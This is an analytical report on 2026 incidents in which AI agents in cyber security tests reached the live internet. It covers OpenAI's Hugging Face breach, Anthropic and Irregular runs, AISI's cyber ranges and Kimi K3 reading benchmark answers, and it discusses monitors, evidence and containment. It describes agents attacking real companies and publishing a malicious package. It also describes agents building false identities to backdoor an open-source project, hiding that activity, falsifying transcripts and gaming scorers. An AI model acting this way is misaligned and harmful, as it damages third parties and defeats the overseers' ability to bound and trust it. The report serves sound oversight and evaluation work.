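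Critics who see a wider problem disagree about what it is. Horatau (2026), writing as a security engineer in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, finds the episode rather ordinary. OpenAI isolated its agents but gave them a shared component with network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that somebody will eventually get out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage. He thinks OpenAI didn't make that assumption, even though it was testing a model trained to find and exploit flaws.

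In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, called a sole focus on securing test environments a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will search just as hard for holes if they have the same motives. She wants companies, researchers and governments to agree on minimum standards so that developers stop producing models that are motivated to cheat.

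The events of early July partly support each of them. Horatau is right that the route out was a familiar kind of mistake, and a package service with no internet access would have closed it. But OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about, and agents found another within two days. Finding every flaw before the agents do is difficult, and it gets harder as the agents improve. Bad isolation let the agents out, but their training explains why so many of them tried, so an evaluator who fixes only the isolation is relying on the next sandbox to have no flaws.

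Outside evaluators can't fix the second problem, because they don't train the models they test. They also may not know whether a developer's training has rewarded this sort of behaviour, so it helps them that OpenAI published its findings.

### Would today's monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI now uses other models to read its agents' written reasoning and flag signs of trouble. The company says that if this system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim would be reassuring if it were right.

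The claim is plausible as far as detection goes. The agents were very open in their reasoning, and some described what they saw on the board as hacking or as clearly unethical, so even a fairly simple monitor could have caught it. OpenAI already had such monitors in July and used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests.

However, OpenAI tested the monitors on records of the incident after adjusting them to catch more of the behaviour involved, so good results were to be expected. The test doesn't show how the monitors would handle a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen yet. OpenAI also gives no figure for how often they raise false alarms, which matters a great deal in security testing, where thousands of agents spend all day planning attacks with permission.

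The agents had internet access from the first minutes of 8 July and took over the Modal customer's program on the morning of 9 July. They first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert only slightly more than a day before that would have protected Hugging Face but come too late for Modal's customer.

OpenAI received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and staff understood what it showed. CyberScoop noted that the company let the run continue and took Artifactory offline only after it failed on 4 July. Another alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI accepts that weak escalation contributed to the incident, and it now expects staff to pause a test if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The 27 June alert was real, so staff following that rule should have stopped the test. But the rule applies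 only if someone classes the alert as severe, and staff misjudged its severity at the time.

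## What went wrong in tests run by outside evaluators?

OpenAI's agents needed zero-days to get from their sandboxes to the internet. Over the next two months, other AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed incidents in which agents attacked real organisations without having to break out, because they already had internet access. Irregular, the commercial tester, had left a connection open by mistake, while AISI had provided one on purpose.

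ComplexDiscovery warned against confusing such cases with sandbox escapes, and the two need different safeguards. OpenAI needed a sandbox without flaws, or at least one whose flaws gave no access to other systems. Irregular needed to check that the connection was off. That check would have found nothing wrong at AISI, where agents used a permitted connection in ways nobody had permitted.

### The open connection at Irregular

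OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar events in its own security tests. It began the search on 23 July, found signs of internet access and stopped all such tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs in which its model Claude might have been able to get online. All three happened in or around test environments that Irregular had built.

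Each run was a capture-the-flag task. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had not told them where they could look for the flag. In fact, some machines in the tests were connected to the internet. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and neither company had noticed the connection.

Telling the models they were offline was probably worse than telling them nothing, because it gave them a reason to treat every website they found as part of the exercise. Security exercises often include realistic imitations of companies and services, so a convincing website doesn't prove that a model has left the exercise. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if it had told them they had internet access.

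Anthropic's first search also missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found another batch of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. SecurityWeek reported that this one also took place in an Irregular environment. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of tests unrelated to security. Software checked them for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, now covering seven runs, and nothing else as serious.

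### How the models responded to real targets

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company it was attacking was real and carried on anyway. In four runs, its task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. Anthropic studied one of these runs in a longer assessment published in September. In that run, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the name, then searched for anything else that belonged to the company. It found a real business with almost the same name, downloaded its users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user's account before the site stopped responding.

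Anthropic later replayed the run, pausing it at different points to question the model. In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 said the company was real, but in 75% it said it had permission to attack. It seemed to assume that a company it could reach from the exercise must have agreed to take part. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model admitted every time that its actions were not permitted.

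An internal research model's assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. The model ran many tests to find out whether its surroundings were real, and wrongly concluded that it had reached a complete replica of the internet. It scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later it recognised the company as real, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

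In July, Anthropic took some encouragement from this, because the newest of the three models had behaved best. The September assessment was less encouraging. Researchers restarted the model from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these replays, so the original decision may have been luck. It might still have stopped later, since even a small chance of stopping adds up over a long run if each decision is fairly independent, but Anthropic doesn't know whether the decisions are independent.

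The January incident also gives some reason to doubt that newer models behave better. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, realised it could no longer complete the task and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times. It also began exploring, broke into an outside organisation's machine and read personal information about someone connected with that organisation.

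A working way to quit might have prevented some of this. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model used the command every time, within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and the research model all went outside the exercise after getting stuck, much as OpenAI's agents did on ExploitGym. According to The New York Times' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Irregular sometimes gives models an impossible task on purpose and scores the techniques they try. Anthropic's account suggests that two of the tasks given to the three models became impossible by accident.

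### The package and the security scanner

Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It found a document suggesting that staff at its fictional target would install a certain PyPI package, so it decided to publish a malicious one for them to install.

Mythos 5 took more than 1,300 actions between choosing the plan and publishing the package. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get an email address. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and eventually found an email provider that didn't require one.

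Early on, the model noted that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. In July, Anthropic identified one of them as a security company's scanner, which installed packages to check them for malware. Anthropic now believes all 15 belonged to security companies doing the same. One scanner exposed its credentials when it ran the package, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. The model had no prior information about the company and mistook the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

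The scanner was meant to install suspicious packages. The security company's mistake was leaving credentials for a live database where the package could read them. Anthropic's July account suggests that the company had treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. A sandbox can keep malicious code from damaging other machines, but it helps little if the code can read a password and send it out. Anthropic reports no similar loss from the other 14 systems.

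Any company that opens suspicious code should assume that the code will steal whatever the scanner holds, so the scanner should hold no credentials that work anywhere else. The same applies to evaluators who run a model's commands or a stranger's benchmark. METR follows this principle by keeping model keys out of its sandboxes.

### Other companies' models and a shared victim

After hearing from Anthropic on 27 July, Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the details on 4 August. A fictional target had the same name as a real website. A model exploited a basic flaw in the real site, then found credentials and used them to operate it.

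Meta disclosed on 6 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked an outside service, according to The Next Web (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Muse Spark, too, had broken into a real company whose website had the same name as the model's fictional target.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during a test by Irregular. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped after detecting that the companies were real. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) states that it reportedly retrieved no information. Irregular says it told all the relevant AI companies in late July, but Google did not confirm the incidents until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had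 reported them. Google had apparently known for about seven weeks by then.

Some of these models probably attacked the same company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that several customers' models targeted the real domain that matched the name of Irregular's fictional company. Opus 4.7 also found signs that others had been there before it, including a user called "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects another AI agent created. Competing developers' models may therefore have repeatedly broken into a little-known company because Irregular happened to pick its name. The AI companies haven't named the victims, so outsiders can't tell how many there were.

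### Irregular's explanation and its critics

The test that accidentally used a real company's name measured whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular says it checks its fictional names against those of real companies, but missed this one. Irregular gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated target, and the vast majority of runs stayed within them. The few that strayed usually did so after hundreds of turns.

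Irregular also says nobody noticed because it often has only 48 to 72 hours to finish thousands of simulations, and because ordinary monitoring software is of limited use when it flags most of what a model is supposed to do in a hacking test. These are fair reasons for slow detection, but they don't explain why nobody confirmed before the tests began that the models were offline. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), called this a matter of "basic control measures".

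The original mistake is also unclear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described a misconfiguration, and Irregular says it made internet access available unintentionally. But Irregular also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential for a realistic test. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had internet access. If that is right, the connection may have been a normal part of Irregular's setup that the AI companies didn't know about. In that case, a better check of the settings wouldn't have helped unless both sides had first agreed what the settings should be.

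Irregular's claim that the problem "originated from a single evaluation scenario" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the four incidents involved a different fictional scenario. A single scenario could explain the attacks on the company with the matching name, but not the malicious package or the research model's intrusion. Irregular focuses on the matching name and says little about the rest.

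According to Techmeme's *AI evaluation lab Irregular's report on its role in hacking incidents*, The Record reported that critics found important questions unanswered in Irregular's account. Outsiders can also check little of what the account says. For example, Irregular states that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but doesn't give the number of simulations or incidents. It published no transcripts or network logs with the account.

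Irregular may not be free to publish much, since its records contain the output of customers' unreleased models and details of the victims. Anthropic released the transcript of the package incident, so other researchers can at least check Anthropic's interpretation of that run.

By early August, Irregular had cut off internet access for the models it tests, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Irregular also promised a white paper on running such tests safely, and OpenAI planned to contribute to it. Irregular doesn't appear to have published the paper by early December 2026.

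### What agents did with permitted access at AISI

From 25 to 28 July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also ran the models with reduced safeguards.

In 10 of these runs, the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

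The most serious case was Mythos 5's attempt to backdoor a real open-source project. The model researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Fake users had put similar pressure on the maintainer of XZ Utils in 2022, but that campaign lasted months, while Mythos 5's attempt took at most a few days.

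A human maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

Agents also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding assistants to run malicious code. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left in public. OpenAI's agents had cooperated in a similar way, but through an internal service.

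AISI discovered all this on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had started on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The agent triggered the alert by using Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions, and might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer.

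Mistakes in the test contributed. In some runs, AISI's instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. But agents in other runs had everything they needed and still went beyond them. OpenAI reports that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents could use the internet for. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

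AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

### Six runs in 141,006 and ten in 122

Anthropic's original count of six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. AISI's count of ten in 122 is about 1 in 12, nearly 2,000 times as high. The two organisations counted different things, so the gap does not show that models behaved 2,000 times worse at AISI.

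Anthropic's total includes every security test in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In many of those tests, Claude may have solved the task or run out of time without ever looking for a connection. AISI gave all of its agents open internet access and a difficult cyber range. A fair comparison would need the number of Anthropic's runs in which a model was stuck on its task and had found a way online, which Anthropic hasn't published.

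The threshold for an incident also differed. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system, while AISI counted runs with any unsanctioned action, including failed attempts. A run in which a model invented a false identity without fooling anyone would count for AISI but not necessarily for Anthropic.

The mix of models also had a large effect on AISI's overall rate, which would probably have been much lower with fewer runs of Mythos 5. That model accounted for 43 of the 122 runs and misbehaved in nine of them, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none. The rate for Mythos 5 is uncertain because some agents reused what others had left behind, so one agent's misconduct could lead to another's.

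AISI had few enough runs that experts could help review all of them. Anthropic relied on an automated search that missed a whole batch, so its count of six was too low.

Anthropic's later experiments show how much the design of a test can change such a rate. The company built simulated tasks that a model could solve only by going out of bounds, and an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of these runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The comparison is more informative than the 82% figure alone, which doesn't predict how often Mythos 5 would do something severely harmful in an ordinary test.

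### Operational failure or model misconduct?

Irregular blames the attacks on the company with the matching name on the test setup. It doesn't think they show anything notable about any particular model, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken in. That is a good argument about the models' abilities, but it doesn't explain why models attacked the site in a few runs and stayed with their assigned target in most.

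In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had told the models that they were offline. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly by interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and by continuing to pursue the task when this could cause harm. Anthropic admitted that its first account had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

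The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic took the responses the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. It could recognise them but rarely did so once it was working towards its goal.

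The researchers also replayed parts of the run with added clues that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention that possibility, but no less likely to continue. When told outright that the system it was contacting was on the public internet, it never uploaded the package as planned, although in 22% of those replays it searched for a simulated place to upload it instead. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the action, and 40% if it came three turns earlier.

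Anthropic was investigating its own product and relied heavily on other models to classify the answers. Its tools for examining a model's internal state gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't express. The replays are better evidence, because they compare the same model's behaviour under different conditions.

Training also seems to have made a difference. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it was blocked. Anthropic released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls removing those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, more training of this kind reduced biased reasoning, a difference that an open internet connection can't explain.

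AISI's view falls between Irregular's and Anthropic's. It accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, but says it had not expected deception this severe. It can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* nevertheless ranks AISI's incidents and the Hugging Face attack as the two most significant disclosures of that period.

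It is a weak defence that nobody had told AISI's agents not to deceive people. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident to include significant uninstructed actions that breach a limit, even an implicit one. Creating false identities to get malicious code approved would meet that definition even if AISI had no written rule against it.

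All the incidents at Irregular needed an open connection, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents. Operational failure explains most of what happened with Opus 4.6, which tried eight times to give up and couldn't, but much less of what happened with Mythos 5. Mythos 5 ignored strong evidence that it was publishing malware on the real internet and, in AISI's test, tried to hide what it had done when someone objected.

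METR may be able to settle some of this. Anthropic has agreed to give it access to staff and transcripts, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. AISI also planned a METR review. Neither review appears to be public yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, was based only on the risk report, not on an investigation of the incidents.

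## Can test results be trusted after the test system is compromised?

The incidents at OpenAI, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute put other people's systems at risk and also cast doubt on the test results.

A result is valid only if the model attempts the intended task, the scorer works as designed, and the transcript records what happened. Somebody also has to be able to read and understand the transcript.

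If the model ends up doing a different task, its score may be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A model that finds the answers online has shown that it can search, which is little evidence of whether it can hack. A broken task can also make a model look weaker than it is. Two of the targets in Anthropic's incidents became unreachable by accident, so a failure there wouldn't show that the model was unable to break in. On ExploitGym, the benchmark that OpenAI's agents were attempting in July, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the assigned flaw impossible to exploit. The benchmark gave them no credit for this, even when they were right.

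Changing the scorer can alter how models compare. On ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 210, a lead of 8%. Counting only flags captured through the assigned flaw, the totals were 157 and 120, a lead of 31%. According to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's scorer counted flags whether or not agents used the assigned flaw, but the instructions still told agents they would fail if they used any other method. An agent that ignored this rule could therefore score as well as one that followed it.

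The published benchmark's check on the method depends on the transcript. To test the language models that judge which flaw an agent used, two of the researchers labelled 59 attempts and set aside one that neither could decide. The GPT-5.5 judge agreed with them on all 58 others, and the Claude Opus 4.6 judge agreed on 56. These are very good results, but they show only that the judges can read accurate transcripts, and a false transcript could mislead even a perfect judge.

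If nobody can read the transcripts, the scores may still be right, but the evaluator cannot tell which ones to throw out.

### How Kimi K3 found the answers

In August 2026, the American testing company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download, had read the answers to one of its tests. Frontier was using benchmark software from the UK AI Security Institute. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) explains that the sandbox blocked most sites, but the model explored its network and found that it could still reach GitHub. It then downloaded the official copy of the benchmark and read the solutions.

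Some early coverage, including The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), called this an escape. According to ComplexDiscovery, Frontier clarified on 8 August that the sandbox had never given the model unrestricted internet access. Frontier had allowed connections to GitHub so that the sandbox could maintain its software packages. The model used a permitted connection, so it didn't have to defeat any barrier. It also didn't try to break into other companies' sites, according to The Star's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026).

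eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reported that Frontier called the open connection a leak in the sandbox, while the UK AI Security Institute pointed to the responsibilities of people who use its software. "Leak" is a reasonable word, but a stronger sandbox that permitted the same sites would have had the same problem. Frontier needed to keep the model away from the answers, either by blocking GitHub or by using tasks whose solutions weren't there.

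The result was useless as a measure of hacking ability. Recording a success would credit Kimi K3 with a skill it hadn't shown, but recording a failure would also be wrong, because the model might have solved the task if it hadn't found the answers. The evaluator should discard the result and rerun the test without giving the model access to GitHub.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, told Bloomberg that Kimi K3's lack of guardrails made it "a very good hacking model". If that means the model is skilled at hacking, the spoiled test doesn't support it. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British institute and its American counterpart, is a better source. It found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models in preliminary tests.

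Singer may have meant that Kimi K3 is more prone to misbehave. The test is some evidence about the model's behaviour, since the model took the answers when it could. But the test doesn't show that Kimi K3 is less restrained than American models, because OpenAI's agents attacked another company while trying to pass a test.

### What cheating could do to a benchmark score

Cheating on a single task may hardly change a model's total score, but a cheating method that works on every task can make the total meaningless. Suppose, for illustration, that 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks are solvable. A model that honestly solves all 700 scores 78%. If it also cheats on the other 198 and the scorer accepts its answers, it scores 100%.

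A score of 100% might make an evaluator suspicious if she knew that some tasks were impossible, but a weaker model could be harder to catch. If it honestly solved 300 tasks and cheated on 400 more, its reported score would be 78% instead of 33%. The best possible honest model would also score 78%, so the evaluator couldn't tell the two apart from the total score alone.

OpenAI's agents had the means to do this within four hours, according to Wijk and colleagues. The scores from these runs are therefore very weak evidence of the agents' hacking ability, although the attack on Hugging Face shows that this ability was considerable.

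Nobody knows how many ExploitGym tasks are solvable. The figure of 700 leaves out the 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's past results. But the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60–70% of all the tasks are solvable with the usual security protections switched off, according to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*. That would be roughly 540 to 630 tasks.

OpenAI's more capable models may have solved tasks that the creators thought were impossible. Or OpenAI may have counted flags that agents captured through other flaws, in which case the figure of 700 is itself too high under the published benchmark's rules.

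An evaluator could check for cheating by including a few tasks she knows are impossible, since any success on them would show that something was wrong. But impossible tasks seem to encourage cheating, as they did at OpenAI, so this check would be safe only in an environment where a model looking for another way to pass couldn't harm anyone.

### How outsiders investigated the OpenAI incident

When the scores are unreliable, investigators have to work from the records. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions those models had, why they joined the attack and whether they tried to hide it. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether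 it was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI also chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the message boards that agents had used in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster.

The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. For the first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. OpenAI gave them a much larger collection after they pointed out that this one was incomplete.

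They then checked the larger collection by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. But parts of many transcripts were missing, so they estimated they had a little over 90% of what the agents did there. This was a good check because it compared two different records, although both came from OpenAI.

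The investigators could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had also withdrawn it from its own researchers. This was a serious limitation because the investigators couldn't replay the attack under different conditions, as Anthropic did with its incidents. They could read what the agents had written about their reasons, but they couldn't test whether different instructions would have changed the agents' behavior.

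OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100, so the public report paraphrases some of the others. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it, but readers cannot verify this.

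The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently only in small and obvious tests. This couldn't have raised an agent's ExploitGym score, because OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts. The falsification matters more to anyone who later uses the transcripts to work out what happened.

OpenAI's stored logs could still be intact despite this finding, because a log that nobody has edited can contain entries that were false when the system recorded them. Up to 13 July, the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the main record after it was written. They were less sure about the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster it ran on. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way but couldn't rule it out.

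### Using a model to investigate itself

The 1,300 transcripts were far too long for three people to read. Many ran to millions of tokens, the pieces of words that language models process. A million tokens is very roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. Even if every transcript were only that long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

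The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had to accept much of it without close checking. Some of the mistakes they did find were serious. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

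GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. Copies of a model are likely to share its habits of judgement, so a copy that reviews a transcript may find the same excuses convincing. The investigators saw signs of this in the case of an agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that reviewed the transcript didn't make clear that the proposal was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI agent recheck the case, it suggested that the first review had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the proposal.

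A second opinion from a model with the same bias is of limited use. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

According to the report, its AI reviewers probably made the agents' reasoning look too innocent, but they may also have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. So readers can't correct for the bias simply by assuming everything was a bit worse than described.

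Some findings depend more than others on the AI reviewers' judgment. The message count came mostly from searching and counting, which people can repeat, but the agents' motives required interpretation. The reviewers labelled the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period, and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. The general conclusion is probably right, since many of the agents gave these reasons in reasoning that the investigators read themselves, but readers shouldn't rely much on the exact figure.

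A model from another company would be less likely to share the bias, but OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts. An openly available model running on OpenAI's own machines would keep the transcripts private, though it might make more mistakes. Anthropic faced the same conflict of interest when it had Claude review transcripts of Claude's own behaviour.

People can measure how well any model reads the transcripts. They can label a random sample themselves before seeing the model's answers, as Wang and colleagues did with their judges. They can also hide transcripts with known misconduct among the others and count how many the model finds. This would reveal consistent leniency or carelessness, but a model that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

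### Was the investigation independent enough?

Critics thought OpenAI had limited the investigation too much, and asked why it left out the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. Some argued that the investigation couldn't be truly independent when OpenAI could remove material from the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back.

METR's own standards support part of this criticism. In July, according to The Decoder, METR argued that investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the investigators interviewed nine researchers and had most of the transcripts, but did not have the main model or the training data. METR also acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI investigation was the narrower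 kind, and its report describes its answers as preliminary.

Wijk and colleagues say in defence of their work that they took no payment apart from the credit they needed for the analysis. They found OpenAI's staff open and cooperative, and the company gave them more data and two more visits than originally agreed. They also admit that they worried about discouraging other AI companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected their drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

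The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure also supports the critics' concern. The pressure probably affected the report's tone and emphasis more than its factual findings. OpenAI gave feedback on both, and the investigators made some changes in response. But the report still describes the attack in detail and quotes agents admitting that it was outside their task, so OpenAI clearly didn't use its right of redaction to hide the main facts.

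The larger problem is that the investigators were asked to examine only part of what happened. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. For the May incidents and the attack on OpenAI's own network, the public has to rely mainly on the company's account. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. But OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, and outsiders still can't check the evidence themselves.

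### What evidence should evaluators keep?

OpenAI's rebuild of Artifactory on 6 July removed some evidence that investigators might have used. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date and none of the old message board's contents. But OpenAI had preserved the old copy's storage on 5 July, so the messages may still exist.

The transcripts were hard to use because they gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators had to estimate when each action happened, and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could find the exact time. Recording the time of each action during the test would have been much easier.

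After a breach, staff have good reasons to delete an intruder's accounts and rebuild the affected machines quickly. If they first disconnect the machines and copy their contents, they can limit the damage without losing the evidence. They should keep at least the following:

| Evidence | What a later reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| The task files, the software images and their checksums | Whether the model faced the intended task |
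| The scorer's code and settings | What the test counted as a success |
| The model, its instructions and its settings | Whether it behaves the same way again |
| The full transcript, with the time of each action | What the model did and what reasons it gave |
| Network logs and records from shared services | Whether the transcript matches what happened elsewhere |
| Alerts, staff messages and decisions | Who knew about the problem, and when |

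A model that is too dangerous to use is still worth keeping for investigators to study. OpenAI moved its research model to restricted storage instead of deleting it, so it could still let outside investigators run the experiments that METR and Redwood Research couldn't.

Evaluators should send copies of these records to a separate system during the test. That system should accept new records but prevent anyone from changing or deleting old ones, and its credentials shouldn't be on any machine used for the test. Keeping logs on a different machine isn't enough if the same stolen credentials give access to both, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

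An evaluator could also send another organisation a checksum of each day's records. In a later dispute, the checksum would show whether anyone had changed the records since it was sent, and the other organisation would never need to see their contents. It wouldn't show whether the records were accurate to begin with, so a reviewer would have to compare them with records from another source, such as the network or the systems the model contacted.

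Evaluators need to keep these records for a long time. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, so a policy of deleting transcripts after six months could have destroyed the evidence. The organisations the models attacked may not have kept their own logs that long, especially if they never noticed the intrusion. ComplexDiscovery recommends deciding how long to keep such logs, and who is responsible for them, before an investigator or a court asks.

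When an outside company runs the test, the contract should specify which records each side keeps. Otherwise, the evaluator might have the network logs while the AI company has the model's reasoning, and neither could reconstruct the whole incident.

A complete archive would also attract thieves, because transcripts of these incidents can contain working passwords, victims' private data and details of unfixed flaws. Evaluators should have the passwords revoked immediately and give reviewers access only to what they need, but keep an unedited original in case someone later questions the edits.

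## How can evaluators contain and monitor a test?

When the incidents of 2026 occurred, evaluators had little agreed practice for containing an agent. For example, *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, leaves agent testing and sandbox configuration to other documents.

Three sets of guidelines have appeared since August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices the company asks of everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, covers tests in which agents can run code or use credentials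 and networks. The three overlap a good deal, but no single control they recommend would have prevented every incident.

### Before the test

Irregular could probably have found the open connection by trying to load an ordinary website from inside the sandbox. Anthropic now wants evaluators to verify the network settings before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox should be able to contact only the model's own service, and the keys for that service should be kept outside the sandbox.

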